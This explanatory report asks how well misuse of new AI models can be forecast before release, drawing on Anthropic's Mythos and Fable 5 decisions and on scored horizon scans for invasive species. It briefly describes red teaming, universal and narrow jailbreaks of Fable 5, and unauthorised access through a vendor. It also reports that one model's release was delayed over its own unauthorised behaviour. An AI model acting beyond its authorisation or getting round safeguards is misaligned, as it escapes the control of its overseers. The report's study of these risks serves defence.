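# How well can misuse of new AI capabilities be anticipated before release?

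## What counts as anticipating a misuse, and how do people try?

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to cause harm, such as by breaking into a hospital's computers. It does not include accidents or the model's own errors. Developers and governments try to anticipate misuse before release, which is when people outside the developer can first use the model through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They use these forecasts to decide whether to release the model, who may have it and what protections to build in.

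Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, faced such a decision in early 2026. On February 24 it opened an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its own staff. In tests the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and it could do so without human guidance. Anthropic reasoned in the system card, its report on the model's tests, that the skills that help defenders could also speed up attacks if the model were broadly available. It decided against a general release and gave the model only to selected organisations, mostly ones that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity work. The company's formal policy on catastrophic risks did not require this restriction, which was based instead on a forecast of what other people would do with the model.

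Anthropic made that forecast in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April 7 announcement. The company expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and warned that cyberattacks could become much more frequent and destructive.

Developers also hold models back for reasons unrelated to misuse. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's own unauthorised behaviour. In November, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic paused the release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests, fell below its standard. Separately, it limited its own staff's use of a model while it strengthened monitoring and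 controls. Of these three decisions, only the pause in releases involved a forecast of misuse.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast of misuse contains several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. In the Mythos case, the kind of misuse was the easiest part to predict. Anthropic's staff had watched the model find and exploit software flaws, so they could say with some confidence what an attacker would want it for.

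They were less definite about who the attacker would be. The April announcement mentions existing state-sponsored attacks from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and refers broadly to adversaries of the United States and its allies. Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, said that many more governments, as well as criminal groups, might join these states. If a criminal gang struck first, a forecaster who had prepared only for states would have anticipated the kind of misuse but not the actor.

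Two months later, Anthropic replaced "before long" with a date range. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also said that, for most of the organisations in the programme, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This figure measures how many people are exposed if an attack succeeds, not how likely such an attack is.

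Anticipating misuse also involves judging whether safeguards will hold. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the first model of that class for general use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that the company now considered its safeguards robust enough. When a classifier detected a request about hacking or dangerous biology, a weaker model answered instead.

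On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, and the company took the model offline for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the model was back by July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

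Anthropic had forecast that narrow jailbreaks would occur and that broad ones would take substantial resources to find, and by that standard the safeguards held. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot tell what standard the government applied. Two parties can judge a forecast differently after the same event if they did not agree beforehand on what would count as failure.

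Loose wording causes the same trouble elsewhere in a forecast. Any increase, whatever the cause, would confirm the warning that cyberattacks could become more frequent, and the word "could" keeps the warning from being wrong if there is no increase. The June forecast is better because it has a window, which opened in December 2026 and closes in June 2027. A scorer would still have to decide how many companies count as "many" and which test puts a model in the Mythos class. Verbal probabilities are worse. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk that Mythos Preview would help someone produce known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", which one reader may take to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million.

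People who run forecasting exercises in other fields have learned to focus on specific issues. Sutherland and Ockendon's *Conservation issues on the horizon* draws on ten years of organising an annual scan for threats to wildlife. They found that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, worked better than general ones, which many people have already heard of and which are hard to respond to.

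### How to score a list of forecasts

Suppose a panel lists 20 specific misuses of a new model and gives each a probability of occurring within five years. Five years later, someone checks which ones occurred. The numbers below are invented.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Occurred | Did not occur | Share that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 40% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
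| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 20 | 9 | 11 | 45% |

The hit rate is the share of forecast threats that occurred within the stated period, here 9 of 20, or 45%. The other 11 are false alarms.

The table doesn't include misuses that the panel failed to forecast. Suppose that 30 misuses occurred in those five years, the nine on the list and 21 others. Each of those 21 is a miss, a misuse that occurred but that nobody on the panel had forecast. Coverage is the share of actual misuses that the panel had forecast, which here is 9 of 30, or 30%.

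Whether 45% is a good hit rate depends on the base rate, which here is the share of all conceivable misuses that occur. If the panel chose its 20 from 200 conceivable misuses, and 30 of the 200 occurred, the base rate is 15%. Picking 20 at random would then yield three hits on average. The panel got nine, so its members had some knowledge of which misuses were more likely.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events occur about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so events given 20% should occur about one time in five. The invented panel does well at 80% and at 20%. At 40%, three of five events occurred when two were expected, but that is weak evidence of a fault. If the five events were independent and each truly had a 40% chance, three or more would occur about one time in three. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and forecasters of rare harms seldom have many. Forecasts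 can also be well calibrated without being useful. A panel that gave all 200 candidates 15% would match the frequencies exactly but wouldn't help a developer decide which to guard against.

A list can have a high hit rate but poor coverage because its makers choose how long it is. If this panel had published only its five most confident forecasts, its hit rate would have risen to 80% while its coverage fell to 4 of 30, about 13%. A cautious expert who names only the obvious threats will likewise look accurate but miss most of the harm. If the panel had listed all 200 candidates, it would have covered everything with a hit rate of 15%. A hit rate therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it. Coverage is much harder to measure because it requires a record of all the misuse that happened, including misuse that those responsible tried to hide.

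Even with good records, these measures have two further problems. They count every event once, so a catastrophic miss weighs no more than a trivial one. Strict scoring would also count an averted threat as a false alarm, even though the warning may have helped avert it. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, a threat that international agreements partly averted after conservationists raised it. The same article describes the purpose of exercises that produce such warnings as preparedness more than accuracy. That is a fair account of why people run them, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often the warnings are right.

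### The species scan

In a horizon scan, experts list, score and rank threats that have not yet arrived. In Britain's 2013 scan of alien species, for example, Roy, Peyton and colleagues set out to rank the plants and animals most likely to reach Great Britain through human activity, establish themselves in the wild and harm native wildlife, all within ten years (*Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, 2014).

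Twenty-eight specialists worked in five groups: plants, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates, vertebrates and marine species. For three months each group searched the literature, drew on its members' own knowledge and compiled candidates, 591 in all. The groups scored every species from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) on arrival, establishment and impact, then multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 125. Multiplying means that one low score can outweigh two high ones. A species with scores of 5, 5 and 1 gets 25, less than the 27 of a species with three 3s. Removing every species that scored below 3 on any count left 245.

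A two-day workshop followed in April 2013. On the first day the group leaders defended their scores to one another, so that a 4 from the botanists would mean roughly the same as a 4 from the marine biologists. On the second day all the specialists joined them, added overlooked species, removed others, and settled the order through open debate and majority votes. They had planned to number every species but soon agreed that they could not. Instead, they put the quagga mussel first, sorted 29 more species into bands (2–10, 11–20 and 21–30) and left 63 in an unranked group of medium risk. Discussion could override the scores, as when they placed the American comb jelly in the 11–20 band even though it had scored 100, the same as every species in the 2–10 band.

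Later scans changed some details. For the European Union's version, Roy, Bacher and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, had each expert score alone before any group discussion, which makes it harder for one confident expert to sway the others' scores. They added a score for spread, which raised the maximum to 625, and cautioned that opinion is not knowledge. Roy, Rorke and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, repeated the British exercise with scores for economic and health effects and a confidence level for each total. The 2025 panel also considered changes in trade, cutting the American bullfrog's arrival score from 5 to 4 because the EU had banned its sale.

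The method suits species that have already caused trouble somewhere else. The 2025 criteria included a documented history of invasion and harm in a similar climate, and a plausible route into Britain. A panel that follows such criteria will tend to overlook emerging alien species, which nobody has yet recorded outside their native range. The 2013 scan also excluded from its scope microorganisms, species likely to spread naturally from their native range, and species that harm only economies or human health. The 2025 participants named the blood cockle as one species that had arrived without appearing on any earlier list, and asked for a review of why.

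Each entry in these lists names a species, a place and a period, so a scorer can calculate hit rates and coverage. The lists can't be checked for calibration because a score of 100 out of 125 does not correspond to any probability.

### The Delphi-style scan of emerging issues

Some threats have not been named yet, and no database lists candidates. To look for these, organisers often use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, began an annual scan of this type after conservationists overlooked the possible environmental harms of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed the harms, which became apparent only much later, though Sutherland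 and Ockendon think conservationists could have foreseen the issue if they had been looking.

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the steps of the seventeenth scan in unusual detail. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people in total, then each submitted two to five issues that might affect wildlife in the next five to ten years. Of the 96 issues submitted, the organisers set aside six about shifts in funding as out of scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.

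Each participant then confidentially scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 on novelty and potential impact. The organisers circulated the list in three different orders because people tire towards the end of a long list. They converted the scores to ranks so that generous and harsh scorers had equal influence. They also dropped issues that more than 55% of the participants had already heard of. Participants could argue for keeping one of these or an issue with a low rank, and one issue was kept this way. Thirty-five issues went forward.

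Before the workshop in September 2025, each participant researched four or five issues that others had submitted. The group debated all 35, scored each again after discussing it, and published the 15 with the highest median ranks. Using the median limits how much one enthusiast can raise an issue's rank. The 15 included the effect of weight-loss drugs on farmland and the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave across battlefields.

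A scan like this can pick up faint signals from many sources, and it is cheap, with an annual budget of £9,000 by Sutherland and Ockendon's account. The organisers deliberately discard familiar threats, however dangerous, so nobody should expect good coverage of all the harm that follows. The results also depend heavily on who takes part, and by 2019 the organisers had struggled to recruit people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. Scoring the results is awkward because the organisers, in reviewing their 2009 scan, had to judge whether each topic had grown in importance, which is a much softer test than whether a mussel has turned up in a river.

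A Delphi panel can also state probabilities, which lets a scorer check its calibration. The exercise is then a form of expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements.

### Red teaming

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to act as an adversary and find harmful uses or weaknesses before a real adversary does. Red teamers try to make misuse happen under controlled conditions, whereas species scanners and Delphi panels reason about what might happen.

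Testers may start with a version of an AI model that has no safeguards, to learn what the model can do. Anthropic used such a version in its assessment of Mythos Preview, and outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other risks. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a harmful task with access to a model than with the tools they already had. Uplift was central to the argument over Fable 5, in which Anthropic defended itself by saying that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing that other public models did not already offer.

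In the second stage, testers attack the safeguards. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours doing this. They were looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, rather than a narrow one that works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but said somebody probably would.

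That caution is justified, because a successful attack in red teaming proves that the attack is possible, but a failed search shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. A team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while a million attempts by the public would produce about 100 successes. Real attackers also learn from one another, which raises their chances further.

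Red teamers can tell a developer a lot about what kind of misuse is possible and how strong the safeguards are. They learn little about who will attack, when, or on what scale, because laboratory tests don't involve real criminals with their own motives and budgets. Red teamers also test only what they are asked to test. Just Security noted that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, a kind of route that a team typing prompts into a model has no chance to find.

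Tests can also become too easy to measure what a model can do. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on many of the most objective measures, so Anthropic relied more on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. Late in the evaluation, the company also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

### Why invasive species and biological security

Most forecasts about today's AI models are too recent to score. Mythos Preview is eight months old, and the period covered by Anthropic's own dated forecast has only just begun. Older forecasts exist for invasive species and for biological security, the field concerned with the deliberate or careless spread of dangerous organisms. Experts in both fields try to anticipate rare, harmful arrivals among a very large number of possibilities, and they recorded forecasts long enough ago for others to check them.

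*Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* compares the list from the 2013 British scan with the species that arrived during its ten-year window, which closed in 2023. Many countries had run such scans, but no earlier study had systematically assessed whether they worked. Species are the simpler case because they have no intentions to guess at and their arrival leaves a record. Biological security adds a human adversary who chooses a method and can change plans when defenders prepare. Both fields differ from AI, especially in how fast the threat changes.

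## How often did forecasts of invasive species come true?

About a third of the species on Britain's 2013 list reached the country within ten years. In *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, Jodey Peyton and colleagues searched national wildlife databases and the literature for the 92 species that the panel had picked from 591 candidates. (The panel reported 93, but its list has 92 names.) The search found that 31 had arrived by the end of 2022. An animal counted as arrived once it was in the wild, while a plant also had to be maintaining its own population there.

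| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Arrived | Share that arrived | Established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 2 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 1 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2 |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% | 4 |
| All | 92 | 31 | 34% | 9 |

Established species have self-supporting populations in the wild. Peyton and colleagues mark them in their list of arrivals but don't count them by rank, so the last column is this report's own count. They give 25% for the bottom band, although 15 of 62 is 24%.

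The top ten forecasts came true far more often than the rest. Nine of the ten species arrived, including the panel's first choice, the quagga mussel, in 2014. The exception was the round goby, a fish from the region of the Black and Caspian Seas. The experts had been slightly less sure that it would arrive. In the scores that Roy and colleagues published in 2014, it had a 4 for arrival, while the other nine had a 5. With only one miss among the ten, this match could easily be luck.

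Below the top ten, rank made little difference. Species ranked 21–30 arrived slightly more often than those ranked 11–20, and 22 of the 82 species outside the top ten arrived (27%). The panel had given up on numbering every species, which seems to have been the right decision given these results.

The experts gave 46 of the 92 species the top score for arrival alone, 5 or "very likely", and 22 of these arrived (48%, reported as 50% in the paper). Of the other 46 species, nine arrived (20%). By this rough check, the scores were informative, but "very likely" meant slightly less than an even chance. An official who read it as 80% or 90% would have prepared for many species that did not arrive.

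Most of the successful forecasts also came true early. Sixteen of the top 30 species arrived, 13 of them between 2013 and 2015 according to the paper, less than three years after the workshop. The panel seems to have been best at spotting species that were already close. This pattern is a good reason to repeat such scans every five years, as Peyton and colleagues recommend.

### What the list missed

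Another 112 non-native species that were not on the list arrived in the same period, so Peyton and colleagues calculate that the scan predicted 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22%. This is the simplest measure of coverage, but it counts all arrivals, and the panel was looking only for species that would harm native wildlife. Most non-native species do not. Of the 2,016 established in Britain, only 194, about 10%, count as invasive.

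In a quick preliminary review, the researchers judged that 24 of the 112 unlisted species may harm wildlife and were uncertain about another 22. They did not recalculate coverage using these judgments. The last two rows below are this report's own calculations, made by dividing the researchers' counts.

| Arrivals that count | Listed | Unlisted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-native species | 31 | 112 | 31 ÷ 143 = 22% |
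| Possibly harmful or uncertain | 31 | 24 + 22 = 46 | 31 ÷ 77 = 40% |
| Possibly harmful only | 31 | 24 | 31 ÷ 55 = 56% |

The lower two rows are the fairer test of the panel, but 56% overstates its coverage. That figure counts all 31 listed arrivals as harmful because the panel expected them to be, but it counts unlisted arrivals only if they looked harmful in the later review. It also leaves out arrivals that nobody has noticed. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015 but was first identified there in 2022, from a photograph of one killed by a cat. People look harder for species on a watch list, so unlisted arrivals are more likely to go unnoticed, which makes coverage look better than it is.

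In the panel's defence, the reviewers judged harm with today's knowledge, and some of the 24 species may have had no record of causing trouble in 2013. But even on the count most favourable to the panel, people who relied on the list had no warning from it about 24 possibly harmful species that arrived.

A panel can cover its chosen scope well and still miss the most expensive threat because it lies outside that scope. Peyton and colleagues cite an estimate that invasive species cost the British economy about £3.9 billion a year, largely because of ash dieback, a fungal disease of trees. The 2013 scan excluded microorganisms, so it could not have listed a new disease of this kind.

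### Was the scan a success?

Peyton and colleagues conclude that horizon scanning is a rapid, affordable and successful way to predict the arrival of high-risk species. The panel had forecast that species would arrive, establish themselves and harm wildlife, but the ten-year check covers only arrival.

For animals, arrival is an easy criterion to meet. Sightings of a lionfish count as an arrival, although nobody recovered a specimen or identified the species. The raccoon also counts, but Roy and colleagues had noted in 2014 that pet raccoons in Britain periodically escaped or were released, so predicting that another would get out within ten years took little foresight. Ten of the 31 arrivals were vertebrates, and none of the ten has established itself.

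Across all groups, nine species became established and officials eradicated three: the Asian longhorn beetle, American water-milfoil and the yellow-legged hornet. (The paper's discussion says four were eradicated, but its results and table say three.) The other 19 have arrived but have neither become established nor needed eradication. If only established species count as correct forecasts, the hit rate falls from 34% to 10%, or to 13% with the eradicated species included.

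Ten years may be too short to judge establishment and harm. Oxford ragwort escaped from a botanic garden in the 1700s and began to spread only in the mid-1900s. The panel also ranked species by the product of three scores, so it could list a species that was fairly unlikely to arrive but would be disastrous if it did. The emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, scored only 3 for arrival but 5 for establishment, so its absence so far is weak evidence that the panel was wrong.

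The experts did better than chance. The paper does not report how many of the 499 rejected candidates arrived, but only 112 unlisted species arrived in total, so the share was at most 22%, compared with 34% of the listed species and 90% of the top ten. The true share is probably much lower, because many of the 112 were harmless species that the panel had no reason to consider.

However, beating a simple rule is harder than beating chance. Of the 31 species that arrived, 19 had already appeared in Britain before 2013 without establishing themselves. Someone with no training in ecology could have predicted that every troublesome species with an earlier British record would return. Peyton and colleagues did not compare the panel with such a rule, but their statistical model suggests that it would have been competitive. Among the 92 species, those with an earlier British record had about a 52%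 chance of arriving, almost the same as the 53% hit rate for the panel's top 30. This comparison favours the rule because experts had already narrowed down the list. A proper test would apply the rule to all 591 candidates.

Counting species that had reached Britain before may also inflate the coverage figure. If the 112 unlisted species were all new to Britain, they should be compared only with the 12 listed arrivals that were also new. Coverage would then be 12 of 124, or about 10%.

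Where possible, the group leaders who had drawn up the list also scored the outcomes. Peyton and colleagues argue that this kept the standards consistent, and they asked other specialists, including botanical recorders, to review the results. Bias could still affect decisions about whether an unlisted species is harmful, since each one judged harmful lowers the panel's coverage.

This kind of scan is affordable for its organisers, who pay for little beyond travel and subsistence. The specialists give their time free. Their time was worth almost £1 million in a similar scan of 13 British overseas territories.

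The check supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The panel's list of ten species about to arrive was very accurate, while about a quarter of the predictions in the much longer list that followed were correct. Nobody has yet tested whether the panel could tell which species would do serious damage.

Results from other countries add little so far. At least four species from scans of Cyprus in 2017 and 2019 have since arrived there: the common myna (a bird), the little fire ant and two mosquitoes that can carry disease. The quagga mussel and the Chinese mitten crab have reached Ireland since its 2017 scan. Italy has recorded two species from its list, the quagga mussel in Lake Garda and a sea squirt in the Venice lagoon. Peyton and colleagues take these arrivals as further evidence that the method is useful, but almost any long list of plausible invaders would produce a few successes.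 They do not compare the arrivals with the length of each list or the number of unlisted arrivals, so the examples give neither a hit rate nor coverage.

### The yellow-legged hornet

The yellow-legged hornet, an Asian species that preys on honeybees and other insects, is the clearest case in which officials acted on the forecast. It reached France in a container of pottery from China, according to UKCEH, the ecology research centre where the 2013 panel met. It was first reported in France in 2004, and Roy and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had anticipated its arrival there. Britain's Non-Native Species Secretariat, the government body that coordinates the response to invasive species, drew up contingency plans after hearing about the hornet in France. The panel then put the hornet in its top ten, scoring it 5 for arrival, 5 for establishment and 4 for impact, and the secretariat used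 the list to develop a system for the public to report sightings.

The hornet appeared in Britain in 2016. *Public reporting is essential for controlling the invasive yellow-legged hornet*, a modelling study of its spread, reports that inspectors found and destroyed 13 nests from 2016 to 2022, 72 in 2023 and 24 in 2024. These add up to 109, the total that Peyton and colleagues give for 2016 to 2023, so their figure probably includes 2024.

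The hornet arrived, but it did not establish itself because inspectors kept destroying the nests. The forecast is therefore a hit if scored on arrival and a false alarm if scored on establishment. If port officials had caught every hornet, even the forecast of arrival would have looked wrong. A government that judged its experts by outcomes alone might stop listening to the ones whose forecasts had helped it most.

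But anyone whose forecast fails can claim that prevention worked, so the claim needs evidence. The destroyed nests are good evidence because they show that the hornet came repeatedly and could breed. There is no comparable evidence for most of the 61 listed species that did not arrive. Border controls may have kept some out, and others may never have been likely to come, but Peyton and colleagues do not separate the two groups.

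Researchers can also estimate what would have happened without any response. *Predicting the spatio-temporal dynamics of biological invasions* (Hassall, Purse and colleagues, 2025) used about 23,000 records to map where conditions suit the hornet. The study then simulated the hornet's spread, using the settings that best reproduced the real invasions of France, Spain and Italy. It ran the same simulation for the UK, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, compared the results with where the hornet actually lives, and concluded that rapid eradication appears to have limited the spread. The study is not fully independent, since its authors include Helen Roy, who led the 2013 scan, and a member of the secretariat that coordinates Britain's response. But it lets other researchers check the claim that prevention worked.

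Roy and colleagues reported that British specialists who met for the new scan in March 2025 cited the responses to the hornet and the raccoon as examples of the method's success. But the National Bee Unit, whose inspectors destroy the hornets' nests, mapped 162 nests for 2025, more than in all previous years combined. It rated 32 of them as high risk because they might already have produced breeding males. By July 23, 2026, inspectors had found another 16 nests, and sightings were running at about the same rate as a year earlier, according to BALI's *Landscapers urged to look out for yellow-legged hornets* (2026).

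The government's Animal and Plant Health Agency still thinks that eradication can work. In *Every sighting matters!* (2026), the agency explains that genetic tests on destroyed nests point to repeated introductions more than to a large resident population. It also warns of a tipping point at which there are more nests than inspectors can trace. In the simulations in *Public reporting is essential for controlling the invasive yellow-legged hornet*, an unreported population overwhelmed inspectors after three to seven years, but with reports from the public and beekeepers they could keep going for at least ten. Jersey, which is much closer to France, may already have passed the tipping point. Jeune (2026) reported about 690 nests there by mid-September in *Jersey "losing the war" against Asian hornets*.

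The panel's forecast of establishment may therefore still come true, but too late to count within the ten-year window. Forecasts of AI misuse are similarly hard to judge once a developer has added safeguards. If no attack succeeds, either the safeguards worked or nobody tried. Counting blocked attempts, as the inspectors count nests, is one way to find out which.

A forecast also has to reach someone who will act on it in time. In November 2026, a cross-party group in the UK Parliament called for time limits on government decisions about high-risk species (Saccone, 2026, *Securing the future for UK pollinators*). The group also wants to judge success mainly by whether native pollinators recover. That is a sensible policy goal but a poor test of a forecast, because pollinators can decline for many reasons unrelated to hornets.

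### A scan of issues instead of species

The annual conservation scan that William Sutherland began was also checked after ten years, and at first it looks more successful. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the 15 issues from the first scan, in 2009, through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

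The hit rate depends on how large an effect must be to count. It is 33% (5 of 15) if only widespread effects count, 73% if moderate effects count too, and 80% if any effect counts. How to classify each issue is also a matter of opinion, and Sutherland led both the scan and the review.

Articles and news stories also measure attention better than they measure effects on wildlife. The reviewers found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues, and more involved in them, since 2009. Organisers of a scan hope for this result, but if the scan itself drew some of that attention, the attention is not an independent test of the forecast.

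Averted threats are harder to credit here than in the hornet's case. No evidence comparable to a destroyed nest proves how real the danger was from unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, the partly averted threat that Mongabay described.

The larger gap is that Sutherland and colleagues reviewed only the 15 issues on the original list, not the issues the panel had left out. Their results therefore don't show whether the list covered most of what came to matter for wildlife over the decade or only a small part of it. Finding out would require asking a separate group, who had not seen the 2009 list, to name the most important new issues of the following ten years, and then counting how many were on it. Peyton and colleagues could estimate coverage only because Britain keeps a register of the non-native species that arrive, whether or not anyone predicted them.

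## Which invaders could be predicted, and which could not?

Most of the listed species that reached Britain after 2013 had turned up there before or were already living nearby. Peyton and colleagues tested whether five features separated the species that arrived from those that did not: how a species feeds; whether it lives on land, in fresh water or in the sea; how many routes people might carry it by; whether it had appeared in Britain before; and how many nearby countries already had it.

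Only the last two helped. In the statistical model, a species with an earlier British record had a 51.6% chance of arriving (95% confidence interval 33% to 70%), compared with 22.6% (13% to 36%) for a species without one. These estimates are rough because the list had only 92 species, and the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

The researchers counted how many of 16 nearby countries and territories, between Portugal and Estonia, had records of each species before 2013. Species recorded in more of these places were more likely to reach Britain, although this result was only just statistically significant. Of the 31 species that arrived, only the brown marmorated stink bug had no earlier record in the region.

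The other three features may still matter. Seven of the nine land invertebrates on the list arrived, but only two of the 18 freshwater ones did. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and the list was too short for the researchers to test combinations of features, such as whether diet matters more on land. Counting routes was also crude. Peyton and colleagues had high confidence in only 3% of the routes they assigned, and a simple count gives a busy container port the same weight as an occasional escape from a zoo.

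### Propagule pressure

Both useful features are signs of propagule pressure, which is how many individuals of a species reach a new place, and how often. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, also includes the number of sites where they land. Any one landing will probably fail, but more landings raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each landing independently has a 1% chance of founding a population, ten landings give a chance of just under 10%, and 200 give 87%. An earlier appearance in Britain shows that the species has a route there, and each nearby country with the species is another place it can come from.

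Peyton and colleagues think their results support this explanation, but also mention others. People who record wildlife may look harder for a species that has appeared before, and so notice more of its returns. Some species may never have left, especially in the sea, where a small population is easier to overlook than a population of raccoons on land.

The result for nearby countries may also be partly circular. British experts know more about species in France than about species in Korea, so nearby species are more likely to be listed and to score highly. A distant species may be listed only because it is notorious for doing damage, even if it is unlikely to arrive soon. The 92 species therefore can't show how much distance matters among all the species that might have come. A fair test would have to include species the experts never considered.

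Some of those did arrive. Peyton and colleagues suggest four reasons why the panel might have missed the unlisted arrivals that now look harmful. In 2013 the experts may have lacked information about a species' effects, lacked information about its routes, not known that it was traded, or had no specialist in that group. Better data and a broader panel would help with all four, as long as the species has already caused harm somewhere.

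### Species with no record elsewhere

Many species have no such history. *Global rise in emerging alien species* (Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues, 2018) measured how common these species are, using 45,984 first records of 16,019 species in 270 regions between 1500 and 2005. A first record is the year people first detected an alien species in a region where it later established itself. Each alien species counts as emerging only once, at its first record anywhere outside its native range.

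Between 2000 and 2005, a quarter of first records were of emerging alien species, meaning species never before recorded as alien anywhere. Even a perfect list in each region of species known to be alien elsewhere would therefore have covered only about three quarters of new arrivals. The share of emerging species varied widely between groups.

| Group | First records in 2000–2005 that were of emerging alien species |
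|---|---|
| Molluscs; invertebrates other than insects and crustaceans | 1 in 2 |
| Crustaceans; vascular plants | 1 in 3 |
| Fishes; mammals; insects | 1 in 4 |
| Birds | 1 in 16 |

These figures cover all established alien species, harmful or not. Peyton and colleagues cite the 25% as though it described invasive species, but Seebens and colleagues did not separate out the harmful ones.

People have moved species around the world for five centuries, yet many species are still becoming alien for the first time. To find out why, Seebens and colleagues built a simple simulation that draws each year's arrivals at random from a pool of species that could become alien somewhere. Over time, more of the draws are repeats, so the share of emerging species, those not drawn before, falls. Heavier trade with the same regions makes it fall faster, because more draws use up the pool sooner. But the observed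 share for plants, mammals and fishes had stayed level for about 150 years.

The simulation matched the records well only when the pool grew, particularly during the 20th century. The researchers think this growth occurred because expanding trade networks reached new source regions, giving more species a way to leave. New fashions in pets and changes in land use and the environment probably added others. Birds differ because many of the species now turning up in new places had already established themselves elsewhere. The researchers estimate that this was true of 65% of the birds in the pool, compared with 24% of the insects.

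Nobody has observed this pool directly, so its growth is an inference from how well the simulation fits. Seebens and colleagues modelled the yearly changes using data on imports, land use and climate, but their models explained almost none of the variation in fishes and insects. The limit on warning lists follows from the records themselves, so it holds whatever the explanation. The supply of alien species shows little sign of running out. *Biological invasions*, a more recent global assessment, found that the rate of new records was still rising in every group except mammals.

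Most emerging species will probably never spread far. More than half of the species in the database have a first record in only one region, while the domestic pigeon has them in 197. Seebens and colleagues concluded that scientists are still far from predicting which newcomers will spread widely.

### Ash dieback

Forest diseases are even harder to list in advance because, according to *Sentinel Trees as a Tool to Forecast Invasions of Alien Plant Pathogens*, most of the pathogens behind forest epidemics were unknown to science before they invaded. *The sentinel tree nursery as an early warning system* gives chestnut blight in the United States, Dutch elm disease in Europe and sudden oak death in both as examples of diseases that arrived unnoticed.

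Ash dieback, a fungal disease, followed the same course. Ash trees began dying in Poland and Lithuania in the early 1990s, and observers at first blamed frost and drought. Scientists took about a decade to find the real cause. According to Forest Research, Britain's public forestry research agency, scientists first described the fungus in 2006, and surveyors first identified the disease in UK woodland in 2012.

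Scientists had recorded the fungus, *Hymenoscyphus fraxineus*, in East Asia since 1990, but they mistook it for *Hymenoscyphus albidus*, a harmless species that lives on fallen ash leaves in Europe. *Hymenoscyphus fraxineus vs. Hymenoscyphus albidus* describes how the invader has since rapidly replaced this relative.

Even a correct identification might not have raised the alarm. In Asia, biologists regarded the fungus as something that fed on the dead leaves of Manchurian ash. Later work, summarised in *Fungal diversity and seasonal succession in ash leaves*, showed that it also lives inside the tree's living leaves and can cause some disease there, but this is far less serious than a threat to the future of European ash. *Invasive forest pathogens in Europe* points out that microbes that are harmless to the trees they evolved with can cause severe disease in trees that have never been exposed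 to them. The danger came from the combination of this fungus and European ash, which nobody had seen before.

A British panel would have had great difficulty naming this fungus as a threat in 1990. A more thorough search of the literature would not have helped, because the literature did not yet identify it. By 2010 the forecast would have been easy, because the fungus had a name and was killing trees across Europe, but it was probably too late. Forest Research reports that the fungus probably reached Britain in the 1990s.

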